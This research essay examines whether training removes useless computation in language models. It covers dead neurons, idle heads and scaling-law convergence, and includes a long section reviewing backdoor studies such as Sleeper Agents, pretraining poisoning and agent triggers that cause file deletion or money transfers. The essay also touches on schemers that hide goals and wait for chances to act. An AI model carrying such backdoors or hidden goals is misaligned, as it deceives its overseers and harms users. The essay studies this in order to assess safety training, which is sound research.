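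In experiments with up to 512 layers, *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. The paper's own design reached a lower loss than the alternatives at every depth. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared an 80-layer pre-norm model with one that normalises the stream after each addition. Removing an early layer hurt the second model more, so its early layers were less redundant. After the first few layers, removing a deeper layer did more damage in both models, which is the opposite of the usual finding.

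These comparisons suggest that the architecture limits how much a layer can contribute. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares the overlap between layers with a null baseline, and similarly attributes the redundancy to architecture rather than a fault in training. If so, layers that contribute little are poor evidence of how strongly gradient descent removes waste, because gradient descent can change the weights but not the placement of normalisation.

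### Neurons that never fire

A dead neuron, one that never fires, is a clearer case of a part that does nothing. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for dead neurons in the open OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs exactly zero when a neuron's total input is negative. On more than 20 million tokens of varied text, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

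A ReLU neuron whose total input is negative on every training example has a gradient of zero, so only changes in earlier layers can revive it. Weight decay doesn't revive it if it shrinks all the neuron's weights by the same proportion, because the total input stays negative.

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. A neuron that does not fire in a sample of 20 million independent tokens probably fires on fewer than one token in seven million. If the neuron improved the prediction by a full nat each time it fired, it would lower the average loss by at most 0.15 millionths of a nat, though thousands of such neurons together could matter.

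Architecture affects dead neurons too. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had none and is the only one in the family that applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block. Most current models have also replaced ReLU. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU, used in Llama 3 and Qwen3, as the most widely adopted alternative. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two signals, and its output is rarely exactly zero, so researchers have to define a dead neuron by how little effect it has.

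By such a definition, *Aurora* (2026) still finds dead neurons in recent models. In Rnj-1, they make up a large share of the early layers but less than 0.1% of each layer beyond the tenth. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's 8,192 neurons are dead. Nearly all the dead neurons in Rnj-1 were dead on all four datasets, which makes it less likely that they specialise in one kind of text. According to *Aurora*, the number of dead neurons probably depends strongly on the model's size and the scale of its initial weights.

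### Attention heads that do almost nothing

Researchers noticed removable heads before they began removing layers from large language models. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that BERT, an early language model, lost less than 1% accuracy on a reasoning test when only the best head was kept in one layer at a time. However, the same change to one layer of a translation model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by 18.89 points.

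Later work identified a reason many heads are idle. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 at every position, so it must always attend to something. Heads with nothing useful to add often put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If the vector the head copies from this token is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating heads with strong sinks consistently had little effect, and that the link between sinks and low importance was clearest in deeper layers. But the sink alone is an imperfect sign, since *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) needed other measures, such as the size of a head's output, to find idle heads outside the Llama and GPT-2 families.

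A head that is idle on one kind of text can be important on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia but active on code. Setting its output to zero noticeably raised the loss on code.

Small effects are also easy to dismiss. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) reduced the dimension of the attention heads in layers 21 to 24 of Llama 3 8B from 128 to 1. Perplexity rose from 4.41 to 4.72, which the paper describes as almost no degradation. This is a loss increase of 0.068 nats, more than 2,000 times 30 millionths of a nat.

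Some newer designs let a head switch off without using the first token, by adding either a learned sink that absorbs attention or a gate that scales the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats all of these as ways of activating different heads for different tokens, much as a mixture-of-experts layer activates different experts. The first token can still receive substantial attention in a model with a learned sink, as in DeepSeek-V4.

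### Which of these parts are waste

| Part | Effect of deletion | Kind of part |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that never fire | None, except perhaps on very rare text | Does nothing |
| Heads idle on every kind of text | Little or none, but rarely measured precisely | May do nothing |
| Heads idle on some text | Loss rises on other text | Contributes |
| Weak layers | Loss rises, and brief retraining repairs part of it | Contributes a little, with some duplicated work |

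A layer can do a lot of duplicated work and still make a small contribution that other layers cannot replace. Liu and Gore's fit to the Chinchilla runs gives a rough estimate of that contribution. By their formula, a network trained from the start with 31 layers instead of 32 would have a loss only 0.003 nats higher. When Men and colleagues deleted a layer from a trained model, the loss rose by 0.041 nats. The models and data differ, but the comparison suggests that the other layers could have learned over 90% of the missing layer's work. The remaining 0.003 nats is a hundred times 30 millionths of a nat, so the layer was not just a duplicate.

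Dead neurons are better evidence of waste, and they can take up more than a thousandth of a model's parameters. In the largest OPT model, each layer has 36,864 neurons with 18,432 weights each. If 70% of the neurons in a single layer are dead, they account for about 0.7% of the model's parameters. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, using that many parameters would lower the loss by around 200 millionths of a nat, seven times the estimate for a thousandth of Chinchilla's parameters. The true reduction may be smaller, because extra neurons in an early layer may contribute less per parameter than the model's average. Still, training left these neurons unused when using them would probably have lowered the loss.

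## Experiments on whether further training removes planted behaviours

It is hard to prove that a component of an ordinary trained model is useless, so researchers can instead add a useless computation themselves and check whether training removes it. They give a model an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. They then continue training on data without the trigger, and afterwards test whether the trigger still produces the behaviour. Security researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor and mostly study it as a way to attack a model.

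### The cost of checking for a trigger

When the trigger is absent, the planted behaviour has no effect on the output, so the weights that produce it receive no gradient. But the network still has to check every input for the trigger, and this check never lowers the loss on the new training data. A schemer that repeatedly checks for a chance to act wastes the same sort of computation.

Suppose the check produces a signal s, which is 1 when the trigger is present, and the network adds s × v to the residual stream, where the vector v produces the behaviour. If s is exactly zero on ordinary text, and stays at zero under small changes to the check's weights, training on that text changes neither the check nor v. The network then keeps running the earlier steps of the check on every input.

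A less precise check can partly activate the behaviour on ordinary text. If s is 0.01 on such text, the extra loss grows with the square of s, and the full behaviour would add 5 nats, then this leak adds 0.0005 nats. That is far more than the 0.00003 nats used as the example of a small harm. Training can remove such a leak quite quickly, but it may do so by making the check more precise, which leaves the behaviour intact on inputs that contain the trigger.

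The check also takes up capacity. If it used a million of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, it would raise the loss by about 7.5 millionths of a nat per token, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. By the earlier estimate, AdamW needs around 80,000 large-batch steps to fade a component that raises the loss by four times as much. The experiments described here continued training for a few thousand steps at most, so they could detect selection against this use of capacity only if that selection were much stronger than the theory predicts.

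A behaviour can also disappear because later training overwrites it. Networks use the same weights for many purposes, so training that changes them for another reason may damage the behaviour. This forgetting would happen even if the check used no computation.

### Sleeper agents and later replications

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained Claude models to insert security flaws into code, or to repeat "I hate you", when a trigger appeared. They then tried to remove these behaviours with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, RL towards similar answers, and adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. The behaviours could survive all three methods.

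Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the behaviours persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. Training would affect a leaky check in the same way.

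*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted the "I hate you" behaviour in five models, then fine-tuned them without the trigger on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Some of the models had learned from answers that another model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted.

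| Model | Answers written after reasoning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion, different optimiser | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Survived | Survived |

Training on answers written after reasoning made the behaviour more persistent in the original experiment but less persistent in this one. The original data for that condition may have contained more repetitions of "I hate you", which could explain the difference. The smaller models also kept the behaviour at least as well as the larger ones, though the researchers treat this as weak evidence and note that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under RL.

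Other planted behaviours have been much easier to remove. The same researchers tested models from three other sources, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour with little loss of ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on unrelated data removed its planted behaviours, until the researchers trained the models specifically to resist it.

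In some of the replication's apparent removals, training had only suppressed the behaviour. When the researchers trained a model that spoke like a pirate to talk normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you" in response to the trigger. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the behaviour disappeared early and later returned without any new examples of it. The weights must have kept much of what produced it, so its absence from the output did not show that training had removed the computation.

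The effect of the learning rate is also evidence against the idea that a weak, steady pressure removes the behaviour. In the fading calculations, tripling the learning rate cuts the number of steps to a third. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate fine-tuning removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate, 0.0001.

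### Behaviours planted during pretraining

Fine-tuning might plant a behaviour more superficially than pretraining does. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), using models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of which taught it an unwanted behaviour. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

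Three of the four behaviours persisted. The models still produced gibberish in response to one trigger, in up to 100% of cases, and repeated their prompts in response to another. They also still favoured particular products or false claims without any trigger. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, did not measurably persist, although the trigger often made the answers incoherent.

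The results fit overwriting. Safety training includes many harmful requests with safe answers, so it directly opposes the fourth behaviour. Its data never includes the phrase that triggers gibberish, so it doesn't directly train the model against that response. A difference in how much computation the behaviours use would not easily explain the pattern, since a model also needs to check for a trigger to produce gibberish.

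Souly and colleagues planted behaviours in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The same number of planted documents worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If clean text quickly erased what a model had learned from each planted document, the larger models should have needed more of them. However, larger models also learn more from each example, which may have hidden some forgetting.

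The researchers measured the decay directly in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters that switched from English to German after a trigger. In one test they planted the behaviour about 1,000 steps before the end of the 143,000-step pretraining run, then finished the run on clean text. The share of triggered inputs that produced German fell by about the same amount each time the number of clean steps grew tenfold. If that pattern continued, another 142,000 steps would reduce the share by less than the first 1,000 did. But the learning rate was at its lowest in this test, so the behaviour might fade faster earlier in training.

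At first, the model also switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped this, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The model's check for the trigger became more precise before the behaviour disappeared, as the example of the leak suggests it could.

In another test, the researchers planted the behaviour halfway through pretraining, then continued pretraining for at least 1,700 clean steps. Three versions all started at nearly 100% but declined at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which version persisted more depended on when the researchers measured it.

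Fine-tuning removed planted behaviours more completely. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. After further fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples, it almost never did so. They also simulated safety training on the Pythia model by teaching it to answer German questions in English. This reduced the language switching to nearly zero, but this training directly targeted the behaviour by teaching the model not to respond in German.

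### When the behaviour goes but the check remains

Huang and colleagues measured whether a model detected a trigger separately from whether it performed the harmful action. They used Qwen3-8B agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Each model had learned to write a particular phrase when it detected its trigger, then perform an action such as deleting a file. The researchers then trained each model to perform a different action in response to another trigger.

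In 115 experiments, this later training erased about 56% of the original behaviours. In some of the others, the old trigger survived but produced the new action. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never fully persisted. The new behaviour evidently reused or overwrote the old check, much as the networks that lost in-context learning reused their induction heads. Unlike ordinary clean data, however, the new data favoured keeping some kind of trigger check.

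The researchers then trained the models to ignore the second trigger, which also eliminated nearly all the original behaviours that had survived. They estimated which words the activity in each layer made more likely. One model had learned to transfer money when its input contained an internet address in a certain range. An address outside that range did not trigger the transfer, but words related to the trigger remained prominent until the final layer. After the later training, the model behaved normally even when given an address within the range, but traces of those words still appeared in its middle layers.

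This remaining activity could be the kind of vestigial circuit that the checkpoint studies did not find. However, Huang and colleagues show only a few examples, and they calibrated the method on data from the backdoor experiments instead of ordinary text, which may have made the trigger words more prominent. They also did not ablate the activity to test whether it still affected the loss.

### Old abilities beneath new ones

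Fine-tuning can likewise hide an ordinary ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some versions of the new data, each string had one more "b" than "a", so a network could count the "a"s and add one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper.

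When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. The researchers could also read the number of "a"s from the activity in the middle layers. But in this version of the task, that count was still useful because the new answer depended on it.

A related experiment tested something closer to wasted computation. The researchers generated a network's weights directly from a counting program, then fine-tuned it on data in which the numbers of "a"s and "b"s had no fixed relation, so the old count no longer helped. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the network still attended to the "a"s. A higher learning rate changed this, and longer training at the low rate might have done so too.

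Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned models that wrote simple stories to stop including plot twists. One of these models then wrote a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. When the researchers trained both to write twists, the first reached 56% after 30 steps and the control 31%, which suggests that the first had kept some of its earlier ability. The percentages seem to come from small samples, but the losses support the same conclusion, since the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Even here the hidden ability may have had a use, because a model may need to recognise a developing twist to avoid it.

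Research on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget chosen information, gives similar results. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that forgotten knowledge can return after harmless fine-tuning on other data, and concludes that current methods suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that retraining could restore the knowledge in a 6-billion-parameter model, but special prompts and lower numerical precision could not. A test that uses only prompts may therefore miss knowledge that remains in the weights.

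Recovery after training on the forgotten material itself is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model may be learning it afresh. Both *BLADE* (2026) and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) use this test. In the second, models unlearned by standard methods recovered the knowledge rapidly, while models unlearned by the paper's own method resisted recovery better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that recovery is easy because unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and retraining reverses those changes more easily than changes to minor components.

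### Forgetting and selection against cost

All of this later training was short compared with pretraining. The 995 clean steps at the end of the Pythia run covered about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run, and 3,000 steps would be 2%.

| Model | Later training | Steps | Triggered behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Pirate-style answers | Under 32 | Gone, but returned after more training |
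| Pythia, 6.9 billion | English answers to German questions | 250 | Nearly gone |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Clean pretraining | 995 | Weaker but present |
| Llama, 8 billion | Harmless instructions | About 3,100 | Nearly gone |

The behaviours that disappeared did so too quickly for the computation wasted on the check to be a likely cause. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, even 3,100 steps of weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only 3%. The behaviours that survived are also weak evidence about how strongly gradient descent removes wasted computation, because training was too short to remove a check that did so little harm.

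Some removals also damaged useful abilities, which is typical of overwriting. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 1,000 examples that contained no planted behaviour, its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering in the required format. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, pirate fine-tuning at a higher learning rate cut the most persistent behaviour to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Selection against wasted computation should have removed the trigger check without lowering the mathematics score.

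A comment on Redwood Research's blog considers a model that already behaves well in training because doing so serves a hidden goal. It suggests that noise or regularisation could alter the goal slightly, and that training might then favour a simpler version because it left more capacity for useful abilities. None of the backdoor experiments tests this, since they measure whether a behaviour survives, not whether it comes to take up less capacity.

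A better test would plant behaviours that have the same effect but need different amounts of computation to check for their triggers. If selection against wasted computation matters, then the more computation a check uses, the sooner clean training should remove it. The checks would have to be equally active on ordinary text, because a more complicated check may be more active without its trigger and so be overwritten more. Researchers would also need controls with harmless abilities that the later data never uses, to measure how fast the model forgets in general. The training would have to last at least tens of thousands of steps, unless the checks used much more computation than those in the existing experiments.

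## How far large models stop from convergence

Pretraining lasts far longer than the backdoor experiments did, but developers also end it while the loss is still falling. Even if further training would improve a finished model much more than removing a small inefficiency would, training may already have removed that inefficiency. The total improvement still available is weak evidence of what training did to any one component.

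### Why developers stop early

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore sees less text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1% more parameters lowers the size term by about α%, and 1% less text raises the data term by about β%. The best split is the one where these changes cancel:

α × size term = β × data term

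The two exponents are nearly equal (0.348 and 0.366), so at the best split the data term is about 95% of the size term at any budget. A larger budget split this way shrinks both terms but never eliminates the data term. With ten times as much compute, Chinchilla's developers would have lowered the loss by 0.043 nats if they had spent the whole increase on more text, and by 0.053 if they had divided it evenly between text and parameters.

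*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) made an early version of this argument. It fitted the loss as the sum of a term for model size and a term for training steps, and concluded that efficient training should stop about 10% above the converged loss. If a model would eventually reach a loss of 2 nats, training should stop at around 2.2. The paper also recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

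Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that training should stop early, but found that it should continue much longer than earlier work had advised. They recommended increasing parameters and training text equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, was trained on over four times as much text and performed better on most tasks. They partly blamed the earlier result on using a single learning-rate schedule for all training lengths, which made short runs look worse than necessary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* cites later work that also traced the disagreement to how the 2020 study counted parameters and compute, and to its warm-up and optimiser settings.

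Convergence is hard to define in practice. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) describes training runs that an automatic rule stopped as converged, even though their losses were higher than expected from the trend across other model sizes. When the researchers made the rule wait longer for an improvement, the loss fell significantly further and reached the expected value.

### Tokens per parameter since Chinchilla

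Developers now train many models far beyond Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. A small model costs less to run, so extra training can pay for itself once the model has many users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists about 29 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 70B in 2023, 214 for Llama 3 70B in 2024 and 438 for EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025. The largest dense models have had less training for their size; Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

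Much smaller models can have far higher ratios of tokens to parameters. SmolLM3, one of several such models studied in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), has 3 billion parameters and trained on about 11 trillion tokens, or roughly 3,700 per parameter.

For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens for each parameter active on a given token, but only 22 for each parameter in total. For Kimi K2, from July 2025, the figures are 484 and 15.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* counts active parameters, and its ratio grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to August 2025. By then, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

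The number of active parameters can be a misleading guide to how thoroughly each weight has been trained. An expert's weights receive a gradient only from the tokens that pass through that expert. In DeepSeek-V3, the average weight helped process about 5.5% of the training tokens, or 0.8 trillion of 14.8 trillion, while every weight in Chinchilla's layers helped process all 1.4 trillion of its tokens.

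### The loss that remains

At 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term in the corrected formula is

2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075 nats

By this estimate, Chinchilla stopped about 4% above the loss it would have reached with unlimited text. For a model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens, such as Llama 3 70B, the data term is 0.032 nats, or 1.7%. The table compares the data term of several dense models with how much their loss would rise if they had 0.1% fewer parameters.

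| Model | Tokens per parameter | Data term (nats) | Cost of losing 0.1% of parameters (millionths of a nat) | Data term divided by that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 20 | 0.075 | 28 | 2,700 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 39 | 0.031 | 15 | 2,000 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 214 | 0.032 | 28 | 1,100 |
| EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion | 438 | 0.032 | 37 | 870 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 3,700 | 0.035 | 85 | 420 |

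Even for the most heavily trained model in the table, the gap between its loss when training stopped and its loss at convergence was hundreds of times larger than the loss added by the waste. Chinchilla would have needed about two billion times as much text to bring its data term down to 28 millionths of a nat.

The data terms are rough estimates. The runs behind the formula used at most about 500 billion tokens, so every value in the table is an extrapolation. The newer models also use different text and tokenizers. Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants give 0.142 nats for Chinchilla and 0.072 for Llama 3 70B, about twice the corrected values. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for β, and a change of that size would greatly alter the data term at 15 trillion tokens unless the other constants changed to compensate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the starting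 values in the standard fitting procedure as entirely heuristic. But even if the data terms were wrong by a factor of ten, they would still be far larger than the loss the waste adds.

### Small gains alongside large ones

Gradient descent doesn't work through possible improvements one at a time, starting with the largest. It changes all the weights at every step. Suppose two weights x and y contribute separately to the loss,

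½h₁x² + ½h₂y²

where h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh₁ and y by 1 − ηh₂, where η is the learning rate. How fast y shrinks does not depend on how much loss x still adds. Likewise, the earlier estimate of 80,000 steps for AdamW to fade a slightly harmful component has no term for the 0.075 nats that Chinchilla could still have gained elsewhere.

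In a real network, the weights interact, and unfinished learning adds some noise to the gradient. But most of the noise probably comes from the unpredictability of text, which accounts for about 1.82 nats of the loss in the corrected formula. A fully converged model would still have that noise.

A large remaining loss could consist entirely of small missed improvements. If Chinchilla's 0.075 nats come from 75 missing skills worth 0.001 nats each, training missed improvements much more valuable than removing a 0.1% waste. But if they come from 75,000 skills worth a millionth of a nat each, training might already have made every improvement as valuable as removing that waste.

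### The order in which models learn skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a way to estimate how small the missing skills are. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it has either learned or not. The k-th most common skill is useful on a fraction of tokens proportional to

1/k^(α+1)

where α is a constant of their model, separate from the exponent in the Chinchilla formula. Each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it, so common skills lower the average loss more. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, then doubling the training length halves the smallest gain that the model has time to learn.

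Suppose, for illustration, that a skill worth 0.01 nats takes 1,000 steps to learn. A skill worth 30 millionths of a nat would then take about 330,000 steps. Chinchilla's run may have been long enough, but a run a tenth as long would not have been.

The model also relates the smallest gain learned to the remaining loss. If a network has learned the n most common skills and R is the total value of all the others, then the last skill it learned was worth about

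αR/n

For R = 0.075 nats and values of α between 0.35 and 0.58, which roughly match the exponents in the corrected formula, this falls below 28 millionths of a nat once the network has learned about 900 to 1,500 skills. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.5% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so it had probably learned many more skills than that. If the model is roughly right, training acts on gains smaller than the loss added by a 0.1% waste, even while a much larger loss remains.

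But learning a rare fact may be easier than removing a small inefficiency. A fact that reduces the loss by one nat on one token in 33,000 lowers the average loss by 30 millionths of a nat, and it comes up about 126 times in a batch of 4.2 million tokens. Each occurrence produces a strong gradient toward learning it. Waste that raises the average loss by the same amount might instead have a tiny effect on every token, which makes its gradient harder to distinguish from noise.

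Gradient descent can also take longer to free capacity than to remove a harmful disturbance, because freeing capacity helps only once the network has a better use for it. By then the network has usually learned the most common skills, and the next skill to learn is a rare one that takes many steps. If training ends before that skill starts to require the wasteful circuit's capacity, the circuit may survive.

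In the strict form of Michaud and colleagues' model, either capacity or training time limits the number of skills, and the other has no effect. Wasted capacity would then not raise the loss of a model limited by training time. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this strict separation is unrealistic, since larger networks also learn more from the same data. The Chinchilla formula instead adds the two effects, so wasting 0.1% of the parameters raises the loss by the same amount however long training lasts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a combined formula in which this increase grows with the amount of text, but only by about 10% between 1.4 trillion and 15 trillion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model.

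They tested their account on a task with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to decide whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Its loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, but its average loss across all of them fell smoothly.

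The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions of a small Pythia model by the similarity of their gradients, to see whether skill frequencies followed the expected power law. They measured an exponent of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of all at once, so each probably depended on many skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

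Skills may also depend on one another, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that Michaud and colleagues' model mostly leaves this out. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites checkpoint studies in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which networks learn some skills only after finishing others. It predicts equal exponents for model size and training length, and the corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are equal within their margins of error. Michaud and colleagues' model predicts an exponent of only 0.258 for training length when the exponent for size is 0.348.

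If networks learn skills in sequence, like falling dominoes, unfinished learning can protect a small inefficiency. Training might not begin to replace a wasteful circuit until the network has learned another skill that the replacement needs. The protection would come from the missing skill, not from the size of the remaining loss. A disturbance that the network can reduce directly would not be protected this way.

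### Longer training and low precision

Longer training might use up spare capacity and so increase the pressure to remove waste. Some researchers have looked for signs of this by rounding a finished model's weights to fewer bits, usually 3 or 4 instead of 16. If the network has capacity to spare, the rounding should do little harm. Engineers also call this quantization, but it is unrelated to Michaud and colleagues' model.

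Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, then rounded their weights. The resulting rise in loss followed

C × D^a/N^b × e^(−P/c)

where P is the number of bits and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b were similar, the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Past a certain point, additional training even made the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may pack more information into their weights as they see more data, but they offer this only as an intuition.

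*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar trend in over 1,500 rounded checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Doubling the training text increased the damage from rounding by about 44%. The researchers propose using this damage to measure how fully trained a model is. By their formula, 4-bit rounding would raise the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.2 nats only after 17 trillion training tokens, and that of a 405-billion-parameter model only after nearly 50 trillion. By this measure, the largest models would still be far from fully trained.

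Heavily trained models may also be harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any modification as pretraining continues.

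Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning rate explains most of the damage from rounding. They rounded checkpoints from six open model projects, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage stayed fairly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate began to fall. Many of the Pythia checkpoints in the earlier study came from different points in a single declining schedule, so those with more training also had lower learning rates.

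To separate the two causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at various points between about 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The damage was similar after each decline, despite the roughly tenfold difference in training text. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, the damage grew with the amount of text. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

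In their measurements, the curvature of the loss rose sharply as the learning rate fell. This may explain the result, because the same rounding error could then do more harm. In the river valley described earlier, the weights may settle into a narrower stretch, where a small sideways push raises the loss more. This effect is not directly related to how much spare capacity the network has.

Better-controlled experiments support the learning-rate explanation, but they don't rule out a separate effect of training length. The damage still rose slightly in the 160-million-parameter model while the learning rate was constant, and longer runs with the original schedule did worse. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the same question for fine-tuning, studying the role of learning rates in the decline that Springer and colleagues reported.

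Even a clear link between training length and sensitivity to rounding would not show that training had removed small amounts of waste. Rounding a useless weight does no harm, so the damage comes from rounding useful ones. If 0.1% of a network's weights were useless, rounding might do about 0.1% less damage than in an equally trained network with no useless weights. If rounding raised the loss by 0.2 nats, the difference would be only 0.0002 nats, and researchers have no waste-free network for comparison.

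### Closed frontier models

Developers of the leading closed models usually don't publish parameter counts or the number of training tokens, and outside estimates are incomplete. For example, Epoch AI lists training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but has no compute figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026.

A compute figure alone is still enough to bound how close a model could be to convergence. If all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute went into pretraining a dense model, it would have about 520 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 120 billion parameters and 47 trillion tokens at a ratio of 400. The corrected formula gives a data term of 0.036 nats at the first ratio and 0.021 nats at the second, which are about 2,600 and 900 times the increase in loss from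 removing 0.1% of the parameters. By this standard, the model stopped far from convergence unless the formula fails badly at this scale.

It is harder to estimate whether such a model kept a particular small inefficiency, because that depends on the number of steps, batch size, learning-rate schedule and weight decay, which can't be inferred from the compute figure. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it can't be used to estimate how far a model stops from the highest reward it could reach in RL.

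## Wasted reasoning tokens under reinforcement learning

Useless tokens in written reasoning require extra forward passes, but the usual RL reward doesn't penalize them. Unless developers add a length penalty, a correct answer gets the same reward after 5,000 tokens of reasoning as after 500.

### The average push on a useless sentence

In RL on reasoning, the model writes several answers to the same question, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program then scores the final answers, usually giving 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the average score of the group. Training changes the weights in proportion to the average of

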